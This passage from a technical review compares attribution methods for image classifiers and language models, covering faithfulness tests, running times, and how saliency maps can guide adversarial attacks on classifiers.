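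Wagner, Köhler and colleagues had already shown this danger in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They optimised a mask on a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, until VGG16 classified the result as a limousine. They called this adversarial evidence. To prevent it, they filtered the gradients so that a unit could be no more active on the masked image than on the original. With the filter, they could no longer produce the limousine classification. Zhang and McMillan credit them with the black-image test.

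### Filtering the gradients

Zhang and McMillan's own filter, ClipGrad, changes the backward pass but not the network's weights or forward pass. It compares each unit's value on the masked image with its value on the original photograph. If the next update would move the value further from the original, the filter sets that unit's gradient to zero. For example, if a unit's value was 2 on the original and is 3 on the masked image, an update may lower it but not raise it.

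They also tried weaker filters that block changes in only one direction. The results for VGG16 show why one diagnostic isn't enough:

| Version of EQO | Insertion | Insertion score kept without the selected channels | Classes produced from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.729 | 79% | 94.7% |
| Blocks all moves away from the original value | 0.512 | 36% | 0.1% |
| Blocks increases in units that were inactive on the original | 0.566 | 42% | 0.1% |
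| Blocks decreases below the original value | 0.557 | 42% | 95.2% |

The first two filters bring the dependence on the original channels back to the level of established methods. The best of those methods had an insertion AUC of 0.487. The last filter does equally well on channel removal but fails the black-image test almost completely, so a normal $\rho$ is not enough to rule out a problem with a method.

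Transformers have no such channels, so the researchers instead mask the patches that supported the original prediction, which works less well. On DeiT-Small, unconstrained EQO kept 45% of its score and the filtered version 40%, but AttnLRP, the transformer version of relevance propagation, kept 47%. The black-image test separated the two EQO versions far more clearly, with 99.5% against 0.1%.

Zhang and McMillan state several other limits. The ratio $\rho$ can only rank methods, because every insertion step changes the network's internal values, even for a good map, and there is no threshold above which a map becomes unfaithful. It also depends on how they select the channels and on setting them to zero, which may put the network in an unnatural state. Replacing channels with their average values instead sometimes gave ratios above 1. They showed the exploit only for insertion tests with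 plain or blurred replacements, and suggest that more realistic filling, such as ROAD's weighted averages of neighbouring pixels, might limit it. All the experiments used single-label image classifiers.

### Whether Ra-NEM and AHA could have the same fault

Neither Møller and colleagues nor Schinagl and colleagues ran either diagnostic. Their methods optimise much the same quantities as EQO, so rerouting is possible. Training on deletion as well doesn't prevent rerouting, since deletion also measures only the output.

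Rerouting is probably less extensive here, because an explainer trained on thousands of images can't tailor a pattern to each one as freely as EQO can. AHA's shifting grid also makes fine patterns harder to exploit. Ra-NEM has no grid and selects individual pixels, but its noise keeps changing which ones. The scores are also less extreme. EQO reached an insertion AUC of 0.844 on DeiT-Small, where the best established method had 0.596, while AHA after refinement was only 0.01 ahead of TIS on ViT-B/16. Wholesale rerouting would probably have raised AHA's score further, but a small amount could still explain its lead.

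Ra-NEM and AHA avoid a more blatant failure. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train the explainer together with a new classifier, which receives only the selected features. One method classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. The explainer had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the classifier had learned to decode it. *Hide&Seek (2026)* extends this analysis to "switch" features, which determine how the output depends on the rest of the input, and shows that the usual training objective selects the wrong features. Ra-NEM and AHA keep the target model's weights fixed, so the target can't learn a code. But as Jethani and colleagues note, a fixed model must then process out-of-distribution images, and EQO exploits a fixed model's existing responses to such images.

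Ra-NEM's own checks are inconclusive. On the ResNet50, replacing pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class after 17% of the image, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. But this is another test of the output, and it used black pixels, which were among the replacements in training. Ra-NEM also passed the parameter randomisation test, with an average rank correlation of 0.051 between maps made before and after the target's weights were randomised. Møller and colleagues take this as evidence that it hasn't simply learned to outline objects. However, the masking network takes the target's internal values as input, and random weights produce values unlike those it was trained on. Its maps would probably change even if it had learned only to outline objects.

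Schinagl and colleagues offer better evidence for AHA. On ROAD, which fills gaps in a way AHA didn't train on, unrefined AHA scored 0.555, ahead of TIS at 0.543. This counts against an exploit that works only with plain or blurred backgrounds, but it doesn't show which internal computation produced the output. On a measure that also uses the sizes of the scores, AHA came second to a method that searches for the best patch order for each image. Its maps also matched hand-drawn object outlines well. That makes scattered adversarial specks unlikely, but the comparison otherwise measures plausibility. The ROAD and outline results cover only unrefined maps, although refinement is closer to what EQO does because it optimises separately for each image.

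In one experiment with a known shortcut, refining the map revealed evidence that the network really used. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a ViT-B/16 with a white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied an explainer trained for the original network to the retrained one. The first map highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses, but over five refinement steps the highlighted area moved to the circle.

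The same experiment shows a weakness of the unrefined maps. AHA's explainer processes the image with a separate network, DINOv3, and uses the target network only for training and refinement. Changing the target's weights after training therefore leaves the unrefined map unchanged. In another test, an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 lost only 9% of its score when applied to ViT-B/16 without retraining. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar parts of an object. They may be right, but the result also means that a map can score well on a network while containing little information specific to it.

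Channel removal requires only the finished map and the target, so anyone could apply it to Ra-NEM's maps for ResNet50 and VGG16. The black-image test would be more informative for AHA on a transformer, and it would be easy to run because the explainer accepts any class as input. Ra-NEM explains only the class the network predicts, so running the black-image test on it would require modifying Ra-NEM.

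## Testing word attributions in language models

A test can darken a pixel gradually, but it can only keep or delete a word. Deleting "is" usually breaks the grammar, and the model's output may change only because the text looks odd. Deleting "not" often leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, so the test adds evidence instead of just removing it.

The output also differs, because a language model answers a question with a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. An attribution explains one of these steps, so an answer of 100 tokens has 100 attributions, and the tester has to decide which steps to test and how to combine the results.

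### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark for text classifiers around comprehensiveness, where high is good, and sufficiency, where low is good. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the text $x$, and $r$ the highest-scored words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r),$$

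where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a model that rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the probability is 0.72. The other probabilities in this table are invented to complete the example:

| Highest-scored words | Only these kept | Sufficiency | These removed | Comprehensiveness |
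|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| a, movie | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The first choice is better on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is still modest, because "witty" remains in the sentence and supports the same answer.

Since the result depends on how many words count as highest-scored, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the drops. They also had people mark the words that justified each answer. For one classifier of film reviews, they compared three attribution methods and a random ranking:

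| Ranking | Agreement with human-marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed most with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agreed least and had the highest. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention's sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the random ranking's 0.487.

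### Soft removal and the number of words kept

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced a soft form of removal to avoid broken sentences, and *ReAGent* (2024) applied it to models that generate text. The test scales the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, it keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets the word's vector to zero. A word with a score of 0.7 is kept whole in 70% of random draws and removed in the rest, so its removal is partial only on average.

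In January 2026, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, showed that these soft scores are biased. They studied decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, as most chatbots do. Their version measures the change in the whole distribution over the next token by the Hellinger distance,

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left( \sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i} \right)^2},$$

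which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $H_0$ is the distance when every word's vector is zero, the scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

The test keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$, its attribution score, when computing $H_{\text{keep}}$, and with probability $1 - s_i$ when computing $H_{\text{remove}}$. Higher values are better for both measures, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency.

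A method whose scores are larger on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test, so the output stays closer to the original. In the comprehensiveness test, it removes more words, so the output changes more. It therefore gains on both measures without ranking the words any better. On long film reviews, with Llama 3.1, the original sufficiency scores were:

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Original soft sufficiency |
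|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the model. Huang and Chan compared eight rankings, and random scores came second, which is clearly wrong. Some researchers divide each result by the result for random scores, as in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). This shows whether a method beats chance, but it can't remove the bias, because dividing every method's result by the same number doesn't change their order.

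The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the expected share of words kept equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Suppose that one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 1.26. The second set is just the square of the first, so after the correction the two methods get identical results at every target. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. With 15 random draws per target, each score takes 285 runs of the model for every output token tested.

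After the correction, random scores fell from second place to last on the film reviews. Attention and Value Zeroing, previously the bottom two for sufficiency, became the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost first place. Across five datasets, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both Llama and Mistral, but Huang and Chan had used the same measures to choose how many of its layers to use for each dataset and model. On one of the two models, its lead also came entirely from a single dataset with unusually large values, and Value Zeroing and attention did better over the other four.

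Fixing the number of words removes one bias, but the test may still fail to identify a useless attribution. For short film-review sentences, random scores still had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine rankings on one model and the second highest on the other. On the same sentences, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency for Llama only when the test kept between about 50% and 65% of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs that much context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

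### Fifty random controls

Basu and Chakraborty released their test, ICE, in March 2026. It compares an attribution's highest-scored words with random sets of the same size. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and calculates how much of the prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{p(r) - p(\emptyset)}{p(x) - p(\emptyset)},$$

where $p(\emptyset)$ is the probability for an empty input. If $p(\emptyset)$ is 0.50 in the film example, keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the prediction. The test then does the same for 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, and the $p$-value is

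$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{50 + 1}.$$

If the attribution beats 46 of the 50 sets, the win rate is 92%, but $p$ is 5/51, or about 0.10. One sentence is therefore weak evidence even with a high win rate. Basu and Chakraborty used up to 500 examples per dataset. DeYoung and colleagues reported a random ranking in *ERASER*, averaged over ten runs, although Basu and Chakraborty say that it had no random controls. ICE adds a control for each example and a statistical test.

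They applied it to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks and on sentiment in six other languages. The main experiments covered only two attribution methods, the gradient and attention weights averaged over the whole model. They left out Integrated Gradients for most of these models because it needed too much memory, and they didn't test relevance propagation.

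The test removes words in two ways. One deletes them, and the other replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away a class. These are win rates for attention:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

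In the first row, the result is strong when words are deleted but worse than chance when they are replaced. The gradient's win rate for the same model and task was about 83% either way, so the choice between deleting and replacing words also changes which method looks better. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both tests and relying on a result only when they agree. Even a result that passes both tests may not hold for a different prompt. With GPT-2 and short film reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% depending on how the instruction was worded.

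With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used the gradient. Basu and Chakraborty call such attributions anti-faithful. The label fits some single sentences well. On a sentence much like the one above, the gradient for Llama 3.1 selected "a" and lost to every random set. But only two of the 18 combinations had win rates below 40%, and many were close to chance, with rates such as 49.4% and 49.6%. Because ties count as losses, an uninformative attribution scores slightly below 50%.

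*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) had already warned that words similar to those people mark may not score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Basu and Chakraborty tested three models on the sentence-pair task, correlating each attribution's win rate with its overlap with human-marked words. The correlations were between −0.02 and 0.03, on 351 to 493 examples each. Agreement with people therefore did not predict faithfulness in this experiment.

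The zero correlation may not extend to better models. In a separate check with several prompts, GPT-2 got between 31% and 34% of the sentence pairs right, about the same as guessing among three answers. A model that can't do the task is unlikely to rely on the words that justify the correct answer. Models that can do it might rely on those words more. The experiment also covered only one dataset and two attribution methods.

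### Mixed texts and faster methods

Another way to avoid relying on human-marked words is to build texts for which part of the answer is known. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, join sentences from different classes into one text, much as Rao and colleagues joined photographs into grids. In a text made of two positive and two negative film reviews, an attribution for "positive" should give positive scores to words in the positive reviews and negative scores to words in the others. Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the total sizes of the positive and negative scores in sentences of the target class, and $N^+$ and $N^-$ the same for the other sentences, with each sentence's total divided by its length. The measure is the share of attribution with the right sign:

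$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + N^-}{T^+ + T^- + N^+ + N^-}.$$

Random attributions score about 0.5. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for a trained model and for one with random weights. The average score was 0.91 for the trained model and 0.51 for the random one. They then compared six methods on three classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.83 and 0.94, and LIME between 0.85 and 0.90. DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, the gradient and a version of gradient times input all scored close to 0.5.

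A score near 0.5 for the plain gradient may be due more to the test than to the method. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient over the numbers in each word's vector. The sign of this average shows what would happen if all the numbers rose together, which doesn't correspond to any change in the wording, so there is no reason for the sign to show which class the word supports.

The right answer is also less certain here than in Rao and colleagues' disconnected grids. A positive review can contain criticism, and attention lets words in one sentence affect how the model processes another. Mariotti and colleagues limited the first problem by using only sentences that the model classified correctly. They found that reordering the sentences made no significant difference.

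DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP also did badly in Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. GradientSHAP averages gradients at a few random points between the reference input and the real one. The model, BERTAgent, rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. These were the times per text on short tweets:

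| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | 4.655 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.454 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |

The two fastest methods took about a tenth as long as Integrated Gradients, but scored worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. The sequential version computes a separate path for each word while leaving the other words unchanged. It took ten times as long as Integrated Gradients and did better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens.

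The tenfold difference in speed depends partly on the settings. Integrated Gradients used 300 steps, but Aghababaei and colleagues found that going beyond 50 hardly changed its comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The extra steps mainly brought the sum of the scores closer to the correct total. If time is proportional to the number of steps, 50 steps would take about 0.08 seconds, less than twice as long as DeepLIFT. The researchers also tuned the reference input and number of steps for Integrated Gradients but ran the two fast methods in their standard form.

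DeepLIFT's poor results may not carry over to larger models that generate text. In Huang and Chan's corrected comparison, DeepLIFT's average was slightly higher than Integrated Gradients' on both measures and both models. But Huang and Chan used only 16 steps for Integrated Gradients, which may have been too few.

### Repairing wrong outputs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, April 2026) collected mistakes that Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters made on standard benchmarks. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token and a better alternative. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' logits, so that the scores would explain why the model preferred the wrong token.

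In one case, the user asked for a Shakespearean travel plan for Japan without commas, and the model soon wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". AttnLRP, the transformer version of relevance propagation, and its predecessor CP-LRP both gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

To compare the methods by measurement, Tan and colleagues took 60 random cases and masked the highest-scored tokens of the input until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

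| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Wrong token displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This tests faithfulness because masking a token displaces the mistake only if the model's output depends on that token. It also tests usefulness because the result, unlike the area under a deletion curve, is roughly the number of places a developer would have to look before finding one that matters. Inputs in the longest benchmark averaged more than 12,000 tokens, so a list of two candidates could save a lot of work.

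When masking displaces a wrong token, the model may choose another wrong token instead of the correct one. Masking also can't make a model give more weight to an instruction, and giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common fault Tan and colleagues identified on each of the four benchmarks. They suggest using the maps to reword prompts, but their experiment masked tokens and didn't test rewording.

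The comparison also doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline. Masking any two words near the mistake might sometimes displace it, so the results give stronger grounds for preferring AttnLRP to the gradient than for judging how good AttnLRP is. The difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is small, and Tan and colleagues say either would do.

The cases were also easier to diagnose than most. Tan and colleagues kept only mistakes where replacing a single token put the model back on a correct path, which left between 17% and 41% of the failures on each benchmark. Reading the maps still took judgement, and before two annotators had discussed their categories, they agreed on whether a map explained the mistake in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of cases in a further round on programming tasks. In mathematics, many mistakes remained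 unexplained even after the researchers had traced relevance through the model's layers. In one, the model wrote the wrong digit after approximating a power, and the researchers suspect that explaining it would require following the calculation through individual units.

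## Running time, and why attacks guided by attributions can be faster

Attribution methods differ in speed by a factor of more than two thousand. The table gives each method's running time in seconds for one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Møller and colleagues averaged their times over three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, while Schinagl and colleagues timed one vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

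| Method | What it runs for each image | Four networks, October 2026 | ViT-B/16, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer (Ra-NEM, AHA) | one forward pass | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| LeGrad | gradients of the output with respect to attention | – | 0.006 |
| Plain gradient | one forward and one backward pass | 0.008 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | dozens or hundreds of gradients | 0.092 | 0.251 |
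| TIS | many forward passes with patches missing | – | 1.167 |
| RISE | thousands of forward passes with random masks | 12.835 | – |
| MDA | a search for the best order of patches | – | 13.645 |

The number of network passes each method needs explains most of the differences in running time. Ra-NEM is faster than the plain gradient because its masking network is smaller than the target network it explains, so a forward pass through the masking network takes less time than a backward pass through the target. RISE takes about as long as computing 1,600 gradient maps because it runs the target network on many masked copies of the photograph.

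Integrated Gradients computes one gradient per step, so even 50 steps require 50 gradients. It takes only about 12 times as long as a single gradient because the graphics card can process many points on its path at once.

MDA is slow because it optimises the deletion and insertion curves separately for every image. Schinagl and colleagues also timed MDA and Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/32, which divides a photograph into 49 large patches instead of 196 small ones. Integrated Gradients took 0.157 seconds with the large patches and 1.6 times as long with the small ones, probably because each pass takes longer. MDA took 1.803 seconds with the large patches and 7.6 times as long with the small ones. Longer passes can't account for all of that increase, so MDA must also run more passes when it has more patches to order.

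### Why timings from different papers can't be merged

Møller and colleagues measured 16.6 seconds per image for RISE on VGG16. Zhang and McMillan measured 6.34 seconds on the same network with an older card, the RTX 3090. They processed as many masked images at once as memory allowed and divided the total time by the number of photographs. This measures throughput, so the reported time can be much shorter than the wait for a single result.

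Even which of two methods is faster can differ between papers. Both papers timed RISE and a 2019 method that optimises a smooth mask for each image. On VGG16, the 2019 method took 3.9 seconds in Møller and colleagues' test, about a quarter of RISE's time, but 33.5 seconds in Zhang and McMillan's, about five times RISE's. Møller and colleagues optimised a mask of one fixed size, 10% of the image, and a different number of masks or optimisation steps could explain the reversal.

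Timings within one paper can be hard to compare too. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Schinagl and colleagues measured 0.004 seconds for Grad-CAM and 0.019 seconds for the related method HiResCAM. Both methods need one forward and one backward pass, and their scores on that network were nearly identical, so the difference must come from the software. AHA took 0.005 seconds for ConvNeXt and 0.016 seconds for ViT-B/16, although its unrefined maps don't require running the target network.

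A twofold or threefold difference in running time between methods therefore means little unless the same people measured both with equal care. A thousandfold difference is safe to rely on. Counts of passes through the network are more reliable than times in seconds because they don't depend on the GPU.

### Counting gradients in attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, define it for a classifier $g$ and an image $x$ of class $y$ as an image $\hat{x}$ with

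$$\arg\max_i g(\hat{x})_i \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures how far the two images are apart and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. An attack is a procedure that searches for such an image. (Other attacks try to alter the saliency map instead of the prediction.)

Many attacks use the same gradients as attribution methods. A one-step attack computes 1 gradient and a ten-step attack computes 10, while an Integrated Gradients map with 50 steps computes 50. The attack's advantage in seconds can be much smaller, because each step starts where the previous one ended and the steps have to run one after another. At 0.008 seconds per gradient, ten steps take 0.08 seconds, almost as long as the 0.092 seconds that Møller and colleagues measured for an Integrated Gradients map.

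Some attacks use attributions to choose which features to change. An attack of this kind can't be faster than the attribution if it computes the full attribution itself. If the map takes $A$ gradients and the search that follows takes $S$, the total is $A + S$, which is more than $A$. With a 50-step map and a ten-step search, it is 60. The attack can take less computation than a full attribution only if it avoids part of $A$:

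- It uses a rough map. With 5 steps instead of 50, the total falls to 15 gradients.
- It reuses the map. If five attempts on the same image share one 50-step map, each attempt takes 20 gradients on average.
- It predicts the scores from earlier examples, so that a new image needs no attribution of its own.
- It receives the scores from a service that returns an explanation with every answer. The attacker then runs only the search, but the total computation is no lower, because the service has paid for the map.

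Computing a full attribution map can make an attack faster than it would be without one, provided the map shortens the search by more than the time it takes to compute. If the map takes 50 gradients and shortens the search from 200 gradients to 100, the attacker saves 50.

### Why rough scores are enough for an attack

An attack needs only a few useful features, or a direction in which to change the input, and many different choices may work. One forward pass shows whether the model now gives a wrong answer, so the attacker can stop at the first success, or try again if the attribution scores were poor.

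An explanation has to be right about every feature, including the ones it marks as unimportant, and no single forward pass can confirm this. Completeness checks only the total of the attributions, and a deletion curve tests the order of the features for one choice of replacement value. A map that is wrong about half the pixels may be useless as an explanation but still good enough for an attack.

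Zhang and colleagues measured how much the quality of the choice matters. They let their attack change only a limited number of colour values in an ImageNet photograph and chose those values in three ways. These are the success rates against ResNet-34:

| Values the attack may change | Highest scores from Integrated Gradients | Random choice | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.5% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
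| 400 | 89.3% | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% |

Choosing 40 values by attribution makes the attack almost three times as successful as choosing them at random. With 1,000 values, about 0.5% of the image, attribution adds less than three percentage points to the success rate, so a better map would help the attacker little. The success of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the map was faithful.

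In this study the attribution also saves memory. The attack uses an approximation to the Hessian, a matrix that records how the gradient at each value changes when any other value changes. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the full matrix has 196,608 rows and as many columns, and would take 144 gigabytes. If the attack may change only 1,000 values, the matrix takes about 4 megabytes. Computing the map requires many gradients, but it makes possible a search that would otherwise not fit in the graphics card's memory.

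Zhang and colleagues compute the map once, before the search begins. JSMA, an older attack they tested, computes a new saliency map after every two pixels it changes, so changing 100 pixels takes 50 maps.

Published attack times may not include the time needed to compute the saliency map. Zhang and colleagues also ran a one-step attack and a 200-step attack on values selected by Integrated Gradients, and the 200-step attack took about 33 times as long. If both times had included computing a map from 50 gradients, the attacks would have needed 51 and 250 gradients, a ratio of about 5. Computing the map's gradients together would raise the ratio somewhat, but probably not to 33. The times therefore seem to apply to an attacker who already has the attribution scores.

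Another way to save computation is to compute the map only when a faster step has failed. Saving an adversarial image as an ordinary file rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, which can undo the attack. The method in *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first uses one gradient to guide the rounding, and computes Integrated Gradients only for images where that isn't enough. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the first step alone succeeded at least 98.7% of the time in all 21 combinations of network and attack, so at most 1.3% of images needed the second step, which requires two maps. If each map takes 50 gradients, the method averages at most about 2.3 gradients per image, compared with 101 if every image went through both steps.

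### Predicting the scores

*ASP* (Yu, Dong and Chen, 2018) attacks new images without computing their gradients. Yu, Dong and Chen computed saliency maps for many training images and used linear regression to find a typical pattern for each pair of classes, such as the pixels that matter most for turning a handwritten 3 into an 8. For a new 3, the attack looks up the pattern and checks the result with forward passes. After the training stage, it was 2 to 100 times faster than earlier attacks on handwritten digits and 2 to 12 times faster on CIFAR-10, with success rates between 87% and 92%.

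One pattern for all 3s can't faithfully explain how the network classified a particular 3, because it ignores how that digit was written and would stay the same if the digit were slightly further to the left. The pattern still works for an attack because most 3s differ from most 8s in roughly the same places, and a forward pass detects the exceptions.

The approach would be harder to apply to a larger problem. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000. Objects in photographs also vary in position and size much more than digits do, so an average pattern would probably be less useful.

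### When choosing features takes little of the time

Choosing features faster can save an attack at most the time that choosing them used to take. In *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured both that time and the total. The models they attacked judge whether two pieces of compiled software do the same thing. An earlier attack found the important instructions by occlusion, removing each one in turn and measuring the change in the model's output. The functions they tested averaged between about 400 and 800 instructions, depending on the compiler settings, so this took many passes through the model. Chen and colleagues replaced occlusion with LIME for two of the models and with GNNExplainer, a method for networks that process graphs, for the other two.

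| Model | Choosing instructions: old → new (seconds) | Whole attack: old → new (seconds) | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 134 → 102 | 2,738 → 2,736 | 0.1% |
| jTrans | 286 → 113 | 3,369 → 3,236 | 4.0% |
| Gemini | 451 → 33 | 3,887 → 3,519 | 9.5% |
| GMN | 598 → 433 | 5,050 → 4,759 | 5.8% |

On Gemini (a code model unrelated to Google's), the new method chose instructions almost 14 times as fast. Chen and colleagues report a speed-up of 12.71 times and a total saving of 10.45%, because they divide the time saved by the new time instead of the old one. Most of the original attack's time went on trying out changes to the code. Choosing instructions took only 11.6% of the time, so even an instant choice could not have saved more than that.

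On SAFE, choosing instructions took 32 seconds less, but the whole attack took only about 2.5 seconds less because the other steps became slower. The comparison doesn't show that attributions are faster than attacks in general, since the old attack already computed a kind of attribution. Chen and colleagues replaced it with one that takes less computation.

In other cases, the attribution takes far less computation than the attack. A robustness evaluation measures how much an input must change before the model fails, so it has to repeat the attack with different limits on the change. Zhang and colleagues tested limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 values. One of their several attacks used 200 steps at each limit, for a total of 1,000 gradients per image, 20 times as many as a 50-step map. Someone choosing between malware classifiers would therefore save a lot of computation by estimating robustness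 from attributions. The estimate is useful only if the maps of robust and fragile classifiers differ reliably, and establishing that requires attacks.

### The cost of testing a map

A full deletion curve for a 224-by-224 photograph requires 50,176 forward passes. At 2 milliseconds per pass, that takes 100 seconds, and testing one method on 1,000 photographs takes about 28 hours. Adding an insertion curve doubles the time. Processing images in batches is faster, but the test still requires far more computation than computing most of the maps it evaluates.

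Most researchers therefore remove many pixels per step. With ten steps, each removes about 5,018 pixels, and the order within a step no longer affects the score. Suppose that removing pixels in the order given by one map drops the output from 1 to 0 at the first pixel, and using another map's order drops it at the 5,000th. The full curves have areas of about 0 and 0.10, but the ten-step curves both have an area of 0.

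If the output never rises during deletion, the error from using $n$ equal steps has a simple limit:

$$\left| \mathrm{AUC}_n - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} \right| \le \frac{h_{\text{start}} - h_{\text{end}}}{n},$$

where $h_{\text{start}}$ and $h_{\text{end}}$ are the outputs before and after all the removals. Within each step, the true curve lies between the heights at the two ends, and these differences add up to the total fall. For an output that falls from 1 to 0, ten steps keep the error below 0.1 and 100 steps keep it below 0.01. The second figure is about the size of AHA's lead over TIS on insertion after refinement, so ten steps may be too few to separate such close competitors.

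This limit doesn't apply when a curve rises in places, as real curves often do. The bound that Møller and colleagues proved for randomly chosen points holds for a curve of any shape. It requires about 185 passes to get within 0.1 of the true area with 95% probability. Getting within 0.01 at that probability would take about 13,500 passes, more than a quarter of the full curve.

Comparing averages is much easier, because errors on different images tend to cancel. If a test uses ten random points on each of 1,000 images, the error in the average area will usually be below 0.01. This takes 10,000 passes in total, fewer than the bound requires for that precision on one image. A benchmark can therefore compare methods using coarse curves, while someone relying on a particular map needs a much finer curve.

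Tests that use a network's internal channels can take less computation than you would expect from the number of passes. Zhang and McMillan's search for the channels that supported a prediction tries up to 2,048 channels of a ResNet50 in every round, but each try reruns only the final classification layer. The selected channels are then used to test every attribution method on that image.

### What a trained explainer saves

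An amortised explainer moves most of the computation from the individual maps to a training stage. If training takes $T$ seconds and the explainer reduces the time per map from $t_{\text{old}}$ to $t_{\text{new}}$, it saves time overall after

$$n = \frac{T}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

maps. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM for a ResNet50 in 700 seconds, after which each map took 0.003 seconds. Their timings give these break-even points:

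| Method it replaces | Seconds per map | Maps needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 9.235 | 76 |
| Optimised smooth mask | 3.349 | about 210 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.046 | about 16,000 |
| Plain gradient | 0.007 | about 175,000 |

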